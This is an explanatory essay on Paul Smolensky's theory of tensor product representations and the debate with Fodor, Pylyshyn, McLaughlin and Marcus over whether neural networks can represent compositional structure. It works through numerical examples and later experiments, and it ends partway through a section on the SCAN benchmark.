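# Paul Smolensky on whether neural networks understand and compose meaning

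## How a network of numbers could hold a structured meaning

Paul Smolensky is a cognitive scientist who works at Microsoft Research and has worked for many years at Johns Hopkins University. Since the 1980s he has argued that a neural network can carry symbolic structure in its patterns of activity, and that the human mind does this.

Smolensky set out to reconcile two descriptions of the mind that are both hard to give up. A brain consists of neurons, each active to some degree at any moment. A list of numbers giving those degrees for a group of neurons is called an activation vector. Artificial neural networks, including the ones behind today's language models, encode all their information in such lists. Linguists and logicians have for centuries described language and thought as arrangements of symbols: discrete items, such as words or the letters in algebra, in definite positions. A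 symbol is either an A or not, and it either comes first in its sequence or doesn't. Activation vectors lack these sharp divisions because any number in them can change slightly.

### What each kind of encoding does well

Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, illustrate the difference with a few related English words. A network trained on a lot of text learns similar vectors for *lock* and *fasten* because the two words occur in similar contexts. Whatever the network has learned about one then carries over to the other automatically. This relies on what the paper calls the Continuity Principle, that a system encodes and processes information in real numbers, which can vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

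A symbol system has trouble here because it treats *lock* and *fasten* simply as two different symbols. But it can easily combine *lock* and *-able* into *lockable*. This is compositionality, the principle that a system encodes and processes a complex whole by combining its encodings and its processing of the parts. The grouping of the parts also matters. *Unlockable* describes a door that nobody can lock if *un-* attaches to *lockable*, but a door that somebody can unlock if *-able* attaches to *unlock*.

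Compositionality helps people understand new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows *lock* and *-able* will understand *lockable* the first time they see it. Handling such new combinations correctly is called compositional generalization. A related idea, systematicity, concerns which abilities come together. For example, a mind that can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats.

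### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
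2. The only good explanation is that the two mental representations have the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part means about the same thing in both.
3. Representations in connectionist networks have no such parts, and the networks' processes respond to statistical association, not to structure.
4. So the mind, at the level where it represents things, is not a connectionist network.

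Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the first premise by imagining someone who learns a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like that. An older argument relied on productivity, the supposed ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, but connectionists could reply that nobody ever understands more than a finite number. Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to argue from systematicity because it doesn't require that idealization.

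The second premise is an inference to the best explanation, and they admit that nobody knows exactly how compositional natural languages are. Idioms are an exception that supports their argument, because knowing *kicked* and *bucket* is little help in understanding *kicked the bucket*, and the idiom is correspondingly unsystematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also granted that a network could implement a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. But the network would then describe only the hardware, and their symbolic account would still be the theory of thought. A connectionist therefore had to explain systematicity without simply rebuilding a symbol system out of neurons.

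In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that the third premise held only for networks that give each concept its own neuron. Where a concept is a pattern over many neurons, he argued, a mental state can have smaller patterns as its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said that this distinction would rarely matter for their purposes, and they had a point, because spreading *John* and *girl* over many neurons does not by itself determine who loves whom. Smolensky still had to explain how a pattern could have parts in positions.

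### The Central Paradox of Cognition

According to Smolensky and colleagues, the brain is apparently both a neural computer, which works in continuous numbers, and a computer that processes compositional structures. They call the question of how one machine can be both the Central Paradox of Cognition, and credit it to Smolensky's 1988 paper.

Smolensky and his co-authors reject the obvious alternative, a hybrid with a symbolic machine and a neural machine side by side, because they think the two kinds of work do not separate cleanly. Their most striking example is the final *t* of *petit* in the French phrase *petit ami*. On their analysis, the sound sits partly at the end of the first word and partly at the start of the second. It has a position in a structure, as a symbol would, but that position is a matter of degree. The example rests on one line of work in linguistics, so a reader might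 not want to rely on it heavily. The case of *lock* requires fewer assumptions. The same encoding of the word has to support both the step to *fasten* and the step to *lockable*, so it is unclear which machine in a hybrid should contain it.

Their conclusion is that a mind must satisfy the Continuity Principle and the Compositionality Principle at the same time. Computing that does so they name neurocompositional computing. By this standard the symbolic AI of the twentieth century kept the second principle and broke the first, while the neural networks of that period mostly did the reverse. (The verdict on the deep learning that followed is more mixed.)

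### What "understanding" means here

In the same paper, Smolensky and colleagues write that traditional neural networks "do not understand that the world is strongly compositional", and cannot, because they lack the compositional encodings needed to understand it. People, by contrast, understand a new situation by encoding it as a new composition of familiar parts and combining their understanding of those parts.

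In this usage, understanding depends on how a system's encodings are built and what that lets it do with new cases. One advantage is that the claim that a network lacks understanding could turn out false, since finding compositional encodings inside the network would remove the stated reason for the claim. The usage is also narrow. It doesn't address consciousness or whether the encodings refer to anything in the world, so a system that flawlessly combined nonsense syllables could in principle count as understanding.

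Many philosophers who ask whether language models understand have reference in mind. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks whether the vectors inside a model trained only on text can have meaning of their own, or only the meaning that people read into them. Smolensky has written little that bears on this. The closest is a hypothesis in the 1988 paper that a system's internal states represent its environment truly to the extent that the system meets its goals there. If the goal is prediction, a state represents the environment truly to the extent that it leads to correct predictions.

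He offered this only as a starting point, and he added that the networks of the day had nothing worth calling an intentional psychology, meaning a psychology of states, such as beliefs, that are about things. The basic training goal of language models is to predict text, so under the hypothesis their states would count as faithful to something. The hypothesis does not obviously settle whether that something is the text or the world the text describes, which was the point in dispute. Smolensky appears to have published nothing on whether language models understand in this sense.

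### Building a tensor product representation

Smolensky did supply a construction, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He says there that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. An earlier version, *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, dates from 1987, so he presumably knew of the attack before it was published.

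Some connectionists thought this work was misguided. They said a network with a good enough learning rule would learn its own way to represent sentences, as children do. Smolensky replied, among other things, that someone would still have to explain how the trained network did it, and that just watching networks run had explained very little so far.

The simplest way to encode a sentence as a vector is to add up the vectors of its words. But addition ignores order, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* have the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which Smolensky co-wrote.

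Giving each word a separate vector for each position, such as one for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, would fix this but leave systematicity unexplained. As Fodor and Pylyshyn had already pointed out, there would be no reason why a mind that has one of these vectors should have the other. The encoding has to mark cats as the subject while keeping it recognizable as the same element that can be the object. Joining an element to its position in this way is called binding.

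A tensor product representation, or TPR, starts by describing a structure as a set of fillers and roles. The fillers are the elements, and the roles are the positions they occupy. In the pair [lock able], *lock* fills the role "left" and *able* fills the role "right". Each filler gets a vector, which is ordinary practice, and each role gets a vector too, which is less ordinary. To bind a filler to its role, one takes their tensor product, written ⊗: multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and lay out the results in a grid. To encode the whole structure, one adds up the grids:

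s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Two-number vectors are enough to show how this works. Let lock = (1, 2), able = (3, 1), left = (1, 1) and right = (1, −1), where the numbers are arbitrary.

Binding *lock* to the left role gives a grid whose first row is 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) and whose second row is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). Binding *able* to the right role gives the rows 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3) and 1 × (1, −1) = (1, −1). Adding the two grids gives the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). The reversed pair [able lock] gives a different grid, whereas plain addition would give the same vector for both orders.

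| Structure | Plain addition | TPR, first row | TPR, second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| [lock able] | (4, 3) | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| [able lock] | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

No single number in the grid stands for *lock*. The 4 in the corner, for instance, is 1 from *lock* plus 3 from *able*. If left had been (1, 0) and right (0, 1), the first column would have been the vector for *lock* and the second the vector for *able*. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier connectionist schemes for structured data were special cases of the TPR, and many of them stored each element separately in this way. In the general case, every neuron can take part in encoding every element.

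Both words can still be recovered from the grid, through an operation called unbinding. Multiplying the grid by half of the left vector, (½, ½), gives the word on the left. The first row gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and the second gives 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is *lock*. Multiplying by half of the right vector gives (3, 1), which is *able*. Unbinding *lock* works here because multiplying the left vector by (½, ½) gives 1 and multiplying the right vector by it gives 0, which leaves *lock* unchanged and removes *able*.

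### When the parts come out exactly

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever each role has only one filler and the vectors of the occupied roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector that picks out its filler and cancels the rest.

The role vectors in the example are at right angles. They don't have to be, but if they aren't, a role's own vector no longer works as its key. Suppose left = (1, 0) and right = (1, 1). The grid for [lock able] now has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). Multiplying it by the left vector gives (4, 3), which is an equal mix of *lock* and *able*. The correct key is (1, −1), which gives (1, 2), the vector for *lock*. If the two role vectors pointed in the same direction, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), no key could separate *lock* from *able*.

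Exact unbinding requires enough neurons to keep the roles independent. Ten independent roles need role vectors at least ten numbers long, so if each filler has 300 numbers, the grid has at least 3,000. When a structure is too large for its network, errors increase gradually, a property Smolensky calls graceful saturation. McCoy and colleagues note that in practice unbinding can remain highly accurate even when the roles are not quite independent.

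It also matters that each role has only one filler. Suppose a network holds [lock able] and [wash er] at once by adding their grids together. The sum is the same as for [lock er] and [wash able], so the network's state doesn't show which two words were stored. Smolensky considers defining roles by neighbours ("the item just before *able*") instead of positions, which keeps these two pairs apart but causes other confusions. The formula does not specify which roles a mind or a network uses, so researchers have to find that out case by case.

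### Both principles in one grid

This scheme addresses the compositional side of the paradox by using the same vector for *lock* in every structure that contains *lock*, whatever its role. A network that has the vectors for two words and two roles has what it needs to encode either order, which is the link between abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. Structures can also nest. The grid for [lock able] can fill the right role of a larger pair with *un-* on the left, which gives one reading of *unlockable*. Binding the grid for [un lock] to the left role, with *able* on the right, gives the other. Each level of nesting multiplies how many numbers are required. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012), the space that holds branching structures of every depth is infinite-dimensional, so any real network can have only a finite piece of it.

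The encoding also preserves continuity, so similar words produce similar grids. If *fasten* is (1.1, 2), close to *lock*, the grid for [fasten able] has the rows (4.1, −1.9) and (3, 1), close to the grid for [lock able]. Whatever a network has learned to do with one structure will therefore tend to carry over to the other. Roles can also blend. The vector (1, 0), halfway between left and right, is a role that belongs partly to each position, and Smolensky and colleagues use this kind of blending to encode the French *t*.

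An encoding is useful only if a network can process it. In the example, changing the sign of the second column in the grid for [lock able] gives the grid for [able lock]. This operation turns the left vector into the right vector and the right into the left, so it reverses any pair of words, including pairs that are new to the network, without looking up what the words are. Smolensky proved a much more general result about the basic operations on two-way branching trees, such as extracting a branch, joining two branches or replacing one symbol by another. Any sequence of these operations, however long, amounts to a single linear transformation of the vectors, which a simple layer of connections can carry out.

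The network produces the same result as a symbol-manipulating program without going through any of the program's steps. Smolensky describes this as computing symbolic functions without symbolic computation, and it was how he avoided merely rebuilding a symbol system. His critics then asked whether *lock* and *able* can cause anything the network does once they are combined in a sum.

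## In what sense the symbols are real

Whether *lock* and *able* do anything inside a network is part of a long-running dispute over whether a theory of the mind needs symbols. Researchers have defended three main positions.

### Three positions

Eliminativism is the view that neural network theories make symbols densable in explaining cognition. Its best-known defenders are the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who built a network in 1986 that learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Young children often say *went* correctly and then switch to *goed* for a while, as if they had just learned the rule "add *-ed*". The network contained no such rule. Smolensky explained in 1988 that connections like the network's can produce *went* reliably while most of the verbs a child knows are irregular. Once many regular verbs arrive, the connections favouring *-ed* overwhelm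 the old ones, and *went* returns only after more practice. For an eliminativist, the rule is a loose summary of what the connections do. In a remark quoted by McCoy and colleagues, McClelland and colleagues wrote in 2010 that symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading".

Implementationalism is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn held it, and McCoy and colleagues also attribute it to a 1998 paper by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Smolensky uses "implementing" in a strict sense taken from computing. If a network implements a symbolic program, the program is a complete and exact description of what the network does at the higher level.

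Smolensky's own view, limitivism, is that networks approach symbol systems in the limit and realize them only approximately in practice. He compares symbolic theories to Newtonian mechanics. If quantum theory is right, Newton's laws are not exactly true of anything, but they are still the right way to explain most of what everyday objects do, and quantum theory explains when they work and how well.

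Some readers did not see this as a distinct position. In commentaries published with the 1988 article, David Touretzky took it for eliminativism, and Stephen Hanson took it for a strong form of implementationalism. Smolensky replied that such readings assume there are only two options, an assumption he called the Extremist Fallacy.

### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky's 1988 account has three levels of description. The conceptual level contains the concepts that people consciously use, such as the words *go* and *went*. The subconceptual level contains a network's individual units, which stand for much finer features. In the past-tense model, one such feature was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", a detail of how a word sounds. The word *go* was a pattern over many of these units. The neural level is lower still, because the units in these models leave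 out much of what neuroscientists know about real neurons.

Smolensky's central hypothesis is that a complete, formal and precise description of intuitive processes, such as perception and fluent speech, is generally tractable only at the subconceptual level. A symbolic description does closely fit conscious rule-following, as when a novice works through instructions one at a time. The word "tractable" leaves open that an exact account of intuitive processes in terms of concepts could exist in principle. Smolensky claims only that scientists could not use it to build models and make predictions.

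A model he built with Mary Riley illustrates what he means by a limit. It answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if the resistance of one resistor increases. The network had many units, each standing for one combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow, and it searched for an overall state that fitted these combinations as well as possible. It contained no statement of Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance.

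Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, this network provably reaches the correct answer, so Ohm's law describes its behaviour perfectly. With less time, errors become more likely. If the question contains contradictory information, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as it can, whereas a simple logical system could deduce anything from a contradiction. The laws therefore describe what the network does under ideal conditions, and the units explain what it does otherwise. Riley and Smolensky built the expertise in by hand and covered only one circuit, so the model is evidence that symbols and networks could be related in this way, but not that they are related in this way in people.

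Besides time, the number of units and the overlap between the vectors in memory can approach a limit. For example, a role's vector retrieves a mixture of *lock* and *able*, which becomes purer as the overlap between the roles shrinks.

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought Smolensky had chosen the wrong episode from physics. Scientists once explained heat by an invisible fluid called caloric. When they came to explain heat by the motion of molecules, they concluded that caloric did not exist, not that it was approximately real. Stich expected them to conclude the same about symbols. Smolensky answered that scientists gave up caloric but kept thermodynamics, the high-level theory of heat, which became more precise. This seems a good answer for symbolic *theories*, but in giving it Smolensky conceded something about symbols themselves. He accepted that they would turn out to be much more abstract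 than the hard, stable objects of the traditional theory.

Another philosopher, Robert Van Gulick, doubted that exactness was the right test. He argued that real neurons would probably fit a connectionist model only approximately too, and that the most useful generalizations might still be at the conceptual level. Smolensky replied that the level at which the exact description holds determines how researchers should work. If it is the conceptual level, they can keep the symbolic operations and translate them into networks; otherwise, they have to rebuild memory, attention and structure in a form natural to networks. This explains why the question matters, but it doesn't show that his answer is correct.

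### Symbolic functions without symbolic algorithms

By 2012 Smolensky was describing the mind/brain at symbolic, vectorial and neural levels. The vectorial level, where TPRs belong, connects the other two. He also distinguished sharply between a function, which specifies an output for every input, and an algorithm, which specifies the steps for computing that output.

Reversing [lock able] is a symbolic function, since one can state it only by mentioning the two elements and their positions. But unlike a conventional program, the network never passes through a state in which *lock* has moved and *able* has not. Smolensky concluded that if his account is right, the mind does not contain the symbol-manipulating algorithms that traditional AI looked for, even though what it computes can be described in symbols.

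This differs somewhat from his 1988 claim that symbols were approximate because the patterns that stood for concepts were imprecise. In 2012 he had theorems in which a network computes a symbolic function exactly, and the network differed from a symbol system mainly in how it did the computation. The theorems cover functions built from the basic operations on trees, and nobody has shown that most thinking consists of these. His networks for grammar can also give approximate results when time is short. They use a partly random search to look for the best structure, and a further process has to push the result towards a pattern that stands for a definite set of symbols. If the search has too little time, the network can make errors, as speakers do.

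### Can a part of a sum cause anything?

The most serious challenge to all this came from Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, which first appeared in 1990, made two objections. One concerns causes:

1. To explain systematicity, mental processes must respond to the parts of mental representations.
2. A process can respond to a part only if that part is actually present whenever the whole is.
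3. The parts of a written sentence are present in it, since nobody can write *John loves the girl* without writing *John*. The parts of a TPR are not present in the network's activity.
4. So processes cannot respond to the parts of a TPR, and TPRs do not explain systematicity.

Smolensky and his critics largely agreed that the explanation has to include structure somehow. The claim that TPR parts are absent is literally correct. In the grid for [lock able], with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), no group of neurons holds the vector (1, 2) for *lock*. The grid alone doesn't determine its parts either, since it is equally the sum of (4, 3) in the role (1, 0) and (−2, 1) in the role (0, 1). The rest of the network singles out *lock* and *able*, because it uses the same vectors in other structures and has connections that can extract them.

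The weak premise is that only something separately present can have an effect. When a pianist plays a chord near a tuning fork, the fork rings if the chord contains its note. The air pressure at the fork has a single value at any moment, with no separate part for each note, but the fork responds only to its own note. Connections that unbind the left role respond to *lock* in much the same way.

This defence was harder to make for Smolensky's earliest answer. In 1988 he took up Pylyshyn's suggestion that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting *cup without coffee* from *cup with coffee*. With crude features, this leaves brown liquid with curved sides, brown liquid touching porcelain, a burnt smell and so on. That is coffee as it appears in a cup, and starting from *man with coffee* would give something different. Smolensky accepted this and said the various coffee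 patterns had a family resemblance, which was enough for them to have similar effects. But if the part changes with its context, it is less clear why anyone who can think one thought must be able to think its rearrangement. TPRs avoid this difficulty because *lock* has the same filler vector in every role.

Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is that a neural network's architecture doesn't explain why minds *must* be systematic. They wanted such an explanation because systematicity seems to be a law about minds. One can wire a network to represent both *John loves the girl* and *the girl loves John*, but one can also wire a network to represent the first without the second, so the architecture allows systematicity but doesn't require it.

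This is true of TPRs, but it is a demanding standard for any theory. Hadley pointed out that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is correct, it is doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better. Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbol systems have a similar problem, because one can write a symbolic grammar that accepts one of the two sentences and rejects the other. Each theory therefore needs an added assumption to predict systematicity. A defender of symbols has to assume that the mind's grammar is general enough to accept both sentences, and Smolensky has to assume that the mind can bind any suitable filler to any suitable role. The objection therefore doesn't favour symbols over TPRs. In *Systematicity redux* (2009), McLaughlin still maintained that thought is systematic and that connectionism must explain this if it is to replace a language of thought.

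Some philosophers accepted that TPRs have real structure and used this against Smolensky. Aydede argued in *Language of Thought* that a language of thought does not need its symbols laid side by side, and that a successful model of Smolensky's kind would therefore be a new sort of language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* defends the related view that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample. If they are right, using TPRs is not enough to make Smolensky's theory an alternative to the classical one. He would have to rely on his other claims, that the symbols are approximate and that no algorithm operates on them.

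### Causes or explanations?

For most of his career Smolensky treated symbols as explanatory but avoided calling them causes. In 1988 Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued that either symbolic parts explain nothing, which is eliminativism, or they explain something, in which case the network implements them. He answered that they explain behaviour approximately. Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton suggested that a mind might manipulate symbols *by* doing something subsymbolic, as a person enters into a contract by signing their name. This puzzled Smolensky. Contracts have causal powers because people recognize signatures and act on them, and he asked what would do the recognizing in a network. He wasn't entirely strict in his usage, though, since the same reply mentions the "causal interactions" of concepts.

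In a 1992 conference paper, Smolensky described symbolic computation as a "higher-level virtual machine" realized in a network. He had already used the term "virtual machine" in 1988 for descriptions that were only approximate, so his use of it in 1992 does not necessarily mean he had moved towards implementationalism.

His 1995 reply to Fodor and McLaughlin was more explicit. By Fodor's account, Smolensky now held that the structure of symbolic trees explains the facts of compositionality "acausally". Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, thought this sounded like "the offer of a free lunch". Explanations of this kind do exist. The fact that doubling a whole number always gives an even number helps to explain what a calculator displays, though evenness doesn't cause any of the electrical activity inside it. Fodor could fairly ask why the calculator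 follows the rules of arithmetic. Its circuits explain that, just as a TPR network's connections, which can act on roles whatever the fillers are, explain why the network follows the symbolic structure. Smolensky therefore had some answer to Fodor's objection.

The 2012 paper maintained the position that the computation did not manipulate the meaningful elements. The wording changed in 2026, when McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, described a language model's behaviour as "causally influenced" by some version of its symbols, after experiments that edited the model's internal vectors.

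These statements can probably all be true, because they use different notions of cause. TPR constituents are causes if a cause is anything that changes the outcome when it is changed, but not if a cause has to be an object that an algorithm retrieves and moves. For example, let *wash* be (2, 0). Adding the grid with rows (1, 1) and (−2, −2) to the grid for [lock able] replaces *lock* with *wash*. Unbinding the left role now gives (2, 0), and unbinding the right role still gives *able*. Smolensky's mathematics had allowed such replacements since 1990, so the change may be mainly one of vocabulary.

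### Symbols that are only partly there

Limitivism treats the match to an ideal symbol system as approximate, and Smolensky thinks some of the departures from discreteness are useful rather than just noise. His main example is French liaison.

French speakers leave the *t* of *petit* silent in *petit copain* and pronounce it in *petit ami*. The sound doesn't clearly belong to either word. The *t* is in the spelling of *petit* and is pronounced in the feminine *petite*, but in *petit ami* speakers pronounce it at the start of the next syllable, and young children sometimes treat such consonants as part of the following noun. Smolensky and the linguist Matthew Goldrick proposed in 2016 that each word supplies some of the *t*.

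Suppose, using invented numbers, that *petit* ends in a *t* with activity 0.5, *ami* begins with a *t* with activity 0.3, and speakers pronounce a *t* when the total exceeds 0.7. In *petit ami* the total is 0.8, so the *t* is pronounced. In *petit copain*, the second word adds no *t* activity, so the total stays at 0.5 and the *t* is silent. *Petite* ends in a *t* with activity 1, which speakers pronounce regardless of what follows. *Ami* also begins with a weak *n* and a weak *z*, which accounts for the *n* sound in *un ami* and the *z* sound in *les amis*. The actual theory uses competing grammatical constraints instead of a fixed threshold. A TPR can encode these partly active elements, called gradient symbols, by giving a filler less than full strength or by blending roles.

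If the analysis is right, a neural network does not merely implement a discrete symbol system in this part of language. Such a system either contains a *t* or doesn't, so it could not exactly describe a grammar that adds half of one *t* to a third of another.

The *t* also counts against hybrids of separate neural and symbolic modules, but Smolensky had other reasons for rejecting them, dating back to 1988. He asked how the two modules would communicate, and how knowledge would move between them as a learner became fluent. In his alternative, a single network stores a verbal rule as a pattern of activity, retrieves it and follows it. Each use also trains direct connections from the problem to the answer. With enough practice, the network produces the answer before it has time to retrieve the rule.

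Many linguists explain the basic pattern in the liaison example with discrete symbols and no fractions. They say that *petit* ends in a floating consonant, which has no position until the next word supplies one. Modellers can also attach numbers to symbols by hand. Smolensky objects that they then need extra machinery for each kind of gradedness, whereas a network has gradedness from the start. This is an argument from simplicity, and its force depends on how many such cases there turn out to be.

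### Marcus and the case for hybrids

Marcus agrees with Smolensky about more than the label "implementationalist" suggests. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) complained that people took him to be arguing against all forms of connectionism, however often he told them that more sophisticated networks existed. He was arguing against networks that could not represent variables, such as the *x* in "the past tense of *x* is *x* plus *-ed*". Both men think the mind needs something like variables and structured representations, and that neurons have to provide them. Marcus considered tensor products for this purpose but objected that the number of units they need grows exponentially as structures nest more deeply.

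Marcus and Smolensky disagree more about what should happen to the symbolic operations. Marcus would keep them and find out how neurons carry them out, while Smolensky would rebuild them. The difference became clearer in *Rebooting AI* (2019), where Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed combining deep learning, which is good at learning from data, with classical AI's methods for representing knowledge and reasoning. Smolensky had discussed a similar arrangement in 1988 under the name "cohabitation" and thought it bland because it left the core of the symbolic architecture unchanged.

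"Implementationalist" is an awkward name for Marcus's later view, because the symbolic part of a hybrid can be an ordinary computer program that no neural network implements. The name fits better for the brain, where any symbolic part has to run on neurons.

In an essay of July 2025, Marcus argued that the language models o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this approach, because they did better when they could write and run computer code. Running code is symbol manipulation, but it happens outside the network. It doesn't settle his disagreement with Smolensky, because a network with approximate symbols inside it could still benefit from an exact tool, as people benefit from calculators.

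### The case against symbols today

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) offer a more moderate successor to eliminativism in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* The group includes Thomas McCoy, Smolensky's collaborator and the first author of the 2026 paper. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and processes it uses (the algorithmic level), and its physical machinery (the implementation level). They keep symbols at the computational level but doubt that we have good evidence for them at the algorithmic level.

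They argue that cognitive scientists inferred symbols from people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has produced before, and learn from few examples, and that neural networks now have these abilities too. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Networks can also learn new rules from a handful of examples if trained on many small learning problems. People are also less like ideal symbol systems than the old argument assumed. Knowledge about the world interferes with both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument is logically valid.

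Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that language models need trillions of words where a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that the models learned from language, code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems. Their argument also has a gap, because successful networks may contain symbol structures, in which case their success is no evidence that minds lack them. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, and say that a better understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems could restore the case for symbols.

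Smolensky can accept part of Griffiths and colleagues' conclusion. Marr's algorithmic level covers both representations and processes, and in Smolensky's 2012 view the representations have symbolic structure but the processes are not symbolic algorithms. His main disagreement is therefore about the representations. Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle it, because a network with symbolic structure in its vectors could give the same answers as one without it.

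## Why deep learning composes only in part

In their 2022 paper, Smolensky and colleagues also asked why neural networks had become so much more capable since the 1980s. They accepted the usual explanation, that researchers now had far more data and computing power, but thought it was incomplete. They argued that the most successful networks also had a limited kind of compositional structure in their design, though their designers had not described it that way. The limits of that structure would help explain what the networks still did badly.

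### Structure in images and in sentences

One of their examples is the convolutional network, long the standard design for processing images. It applies the same small feature detectors to every patch of an image, and each layer combines its results for neighbouring patches into a result for a larger patch. The network thus builds its analysis of the whole image from analyses of its parts. But these parts are regions of space, and spatial structure doesn't help represent the parts of a plan, which are smaller plans.

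Their other example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For each word, a transformer layer computes a weighted sum of information from the vectors of other words. The weights amount to a graph, a set of links of varying strength between the words. In *cats chase dogs*, a layer might link *chase* strongly to *cats*. Some of the links transformers learn match relations that linguists recognize.

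Smolensky and colleagues say transformers are not fully compositional, even though a graph can describe plans and sentences as well as images, because each layer's graph exists only as a flow of information and disappears once the layer has used it. Later layers receive the resulting word vectors, but no vector that encodes which words the layer linked or how they were related.

This is true of the weights themselves, which a standard transformer does not pass on. It doesn't follow that later layers cannot recover the links. A layer usually has several attention heads, each of which computes its own graph and multiplies what it sends by its own matrix. If one head always links verbs to their subjects, then everything that arrives through its matrix carries a mark of being a subject, much as a role vector would provide. Later layers could learn to read that mark. So the argument shows that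 a transformer *need not* keep a record of its graph, but not that it can't. (Researchers have in fact found TPR structure in networks that nobody designed to have it.)

### Three generations

Smolensky and colleagues call convolutional networks and transformers the first generation of neurocompositional computing. In the second generation, designers build TPRs into the network. For example, one modified transformer computes several role vectors for each word, computes a filler for each role from the other words, and binds each filler to its role. The roles label the links between words, and later layers can use these labels. When this network learned to solve mathematics problems, its vector for a digit in a divisor included a role that the researchers could interpret as "denominator", with a filler that came from the numerator.

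The third generation did not exist yet. It was their name for networks that would fix three shortfalls of the second:

- TPRs separate fillers from roles, but nothing pushed the networks to use this separation when they learned how to process the encodings.
- The networks could not nest one structure inside another, although TPRs allow it.
- They did not search for the structure that best satisfies many constraints at once, as Smolensky's networks for grammar do.

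The first of these is the hardest to reconcile with the diagnosis, because it allows for a network that has compositional encodings and still fails to generalize compositionally.

### Copying five digits

To compare the generations, Smolensky and colleagues gave networks the simple task of reading a string of five digits, encoding it, and reproducing it. They withheld from training every string with a 1 in first position, or a 2 in second position, and so on. For example, they withheld 3 9 7 4 7 because it has a 4 in fourth position. A network could copy that string only by combining what it had learned about 4s in other positions with what it had learned about other digits in fourth position.

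They trained 100 networks of each type and counted how many could copy every possible string without error. None of the long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design with little compositional structure, could do it. About a third of the transformers could, and so could over two thirds of the transformers with TPRs. The LSTMs tended to move a digit to the wrong place, for example by turning 3 9 7 4 7 into 3 9 4 7 7. The TPR networks also learned to copy the ordinary strings with about a tenth as many training examples.

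A perfect score is a strict standard, since a network failed if it miscopied even one of the 100,000 strings possible with ten digits. Both kinds of transformer had high average accuracy on the withheld strings, so TPRs mainly made a perfect score more likely. The task also suits TPRs unusually well, because copying requires little more than keeping track of which digit is where.

A larger system from 2020 handled a messier task, turning problems stated in English into Lisp programs. It produced a sequence of TPRs, each holding an operation and what it operates on, whereas earlier systems had produced one symbol at a time. It set a new record and correctly wrote some programs as long as 55 commands.

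### Reading and editing the encodings

Smolensky and colleagues also claim that networks with TPRs are easier to understand and control. One network they describe answered questions about Wikipedia articles and learned roles that partly matched grammatical categories, such as plurals. It sometimes gave the *Who* in *Dr. Who* the filler it normally used for a question word, and it was then five times more likely to answer incorrectly. The researchers could therefore trace some wrong answers to this error.

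Their example of control comes from a network that translated commands into actions. In its vector for *jump twice*, they replaced the part for *twice* with the part for *thrice*, and the output changed from two jumps to three. In a harder case, they changed five words of an eight-word command this way, and the output changed from 13 actions to the 30 that the new command required.

This is good evidence that people can edit an encoding once they know its fillers and roles. It is weaker evidence for building TPRs into networks, because this was a standard network and the researchers worked out its roles after training. The command language was also tiny, and even in the question-answering network only some roles had a clear interpretation.

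### SCAN and COGS

That command language came from SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. In one version, the training data contain *jump* only as a command by itself, and the test uses it in longer commands. Another version tests commands that require longer sequences of actions than those in training. The networks of the time learned the training commands almost perfectly but failed badly on the new ones.

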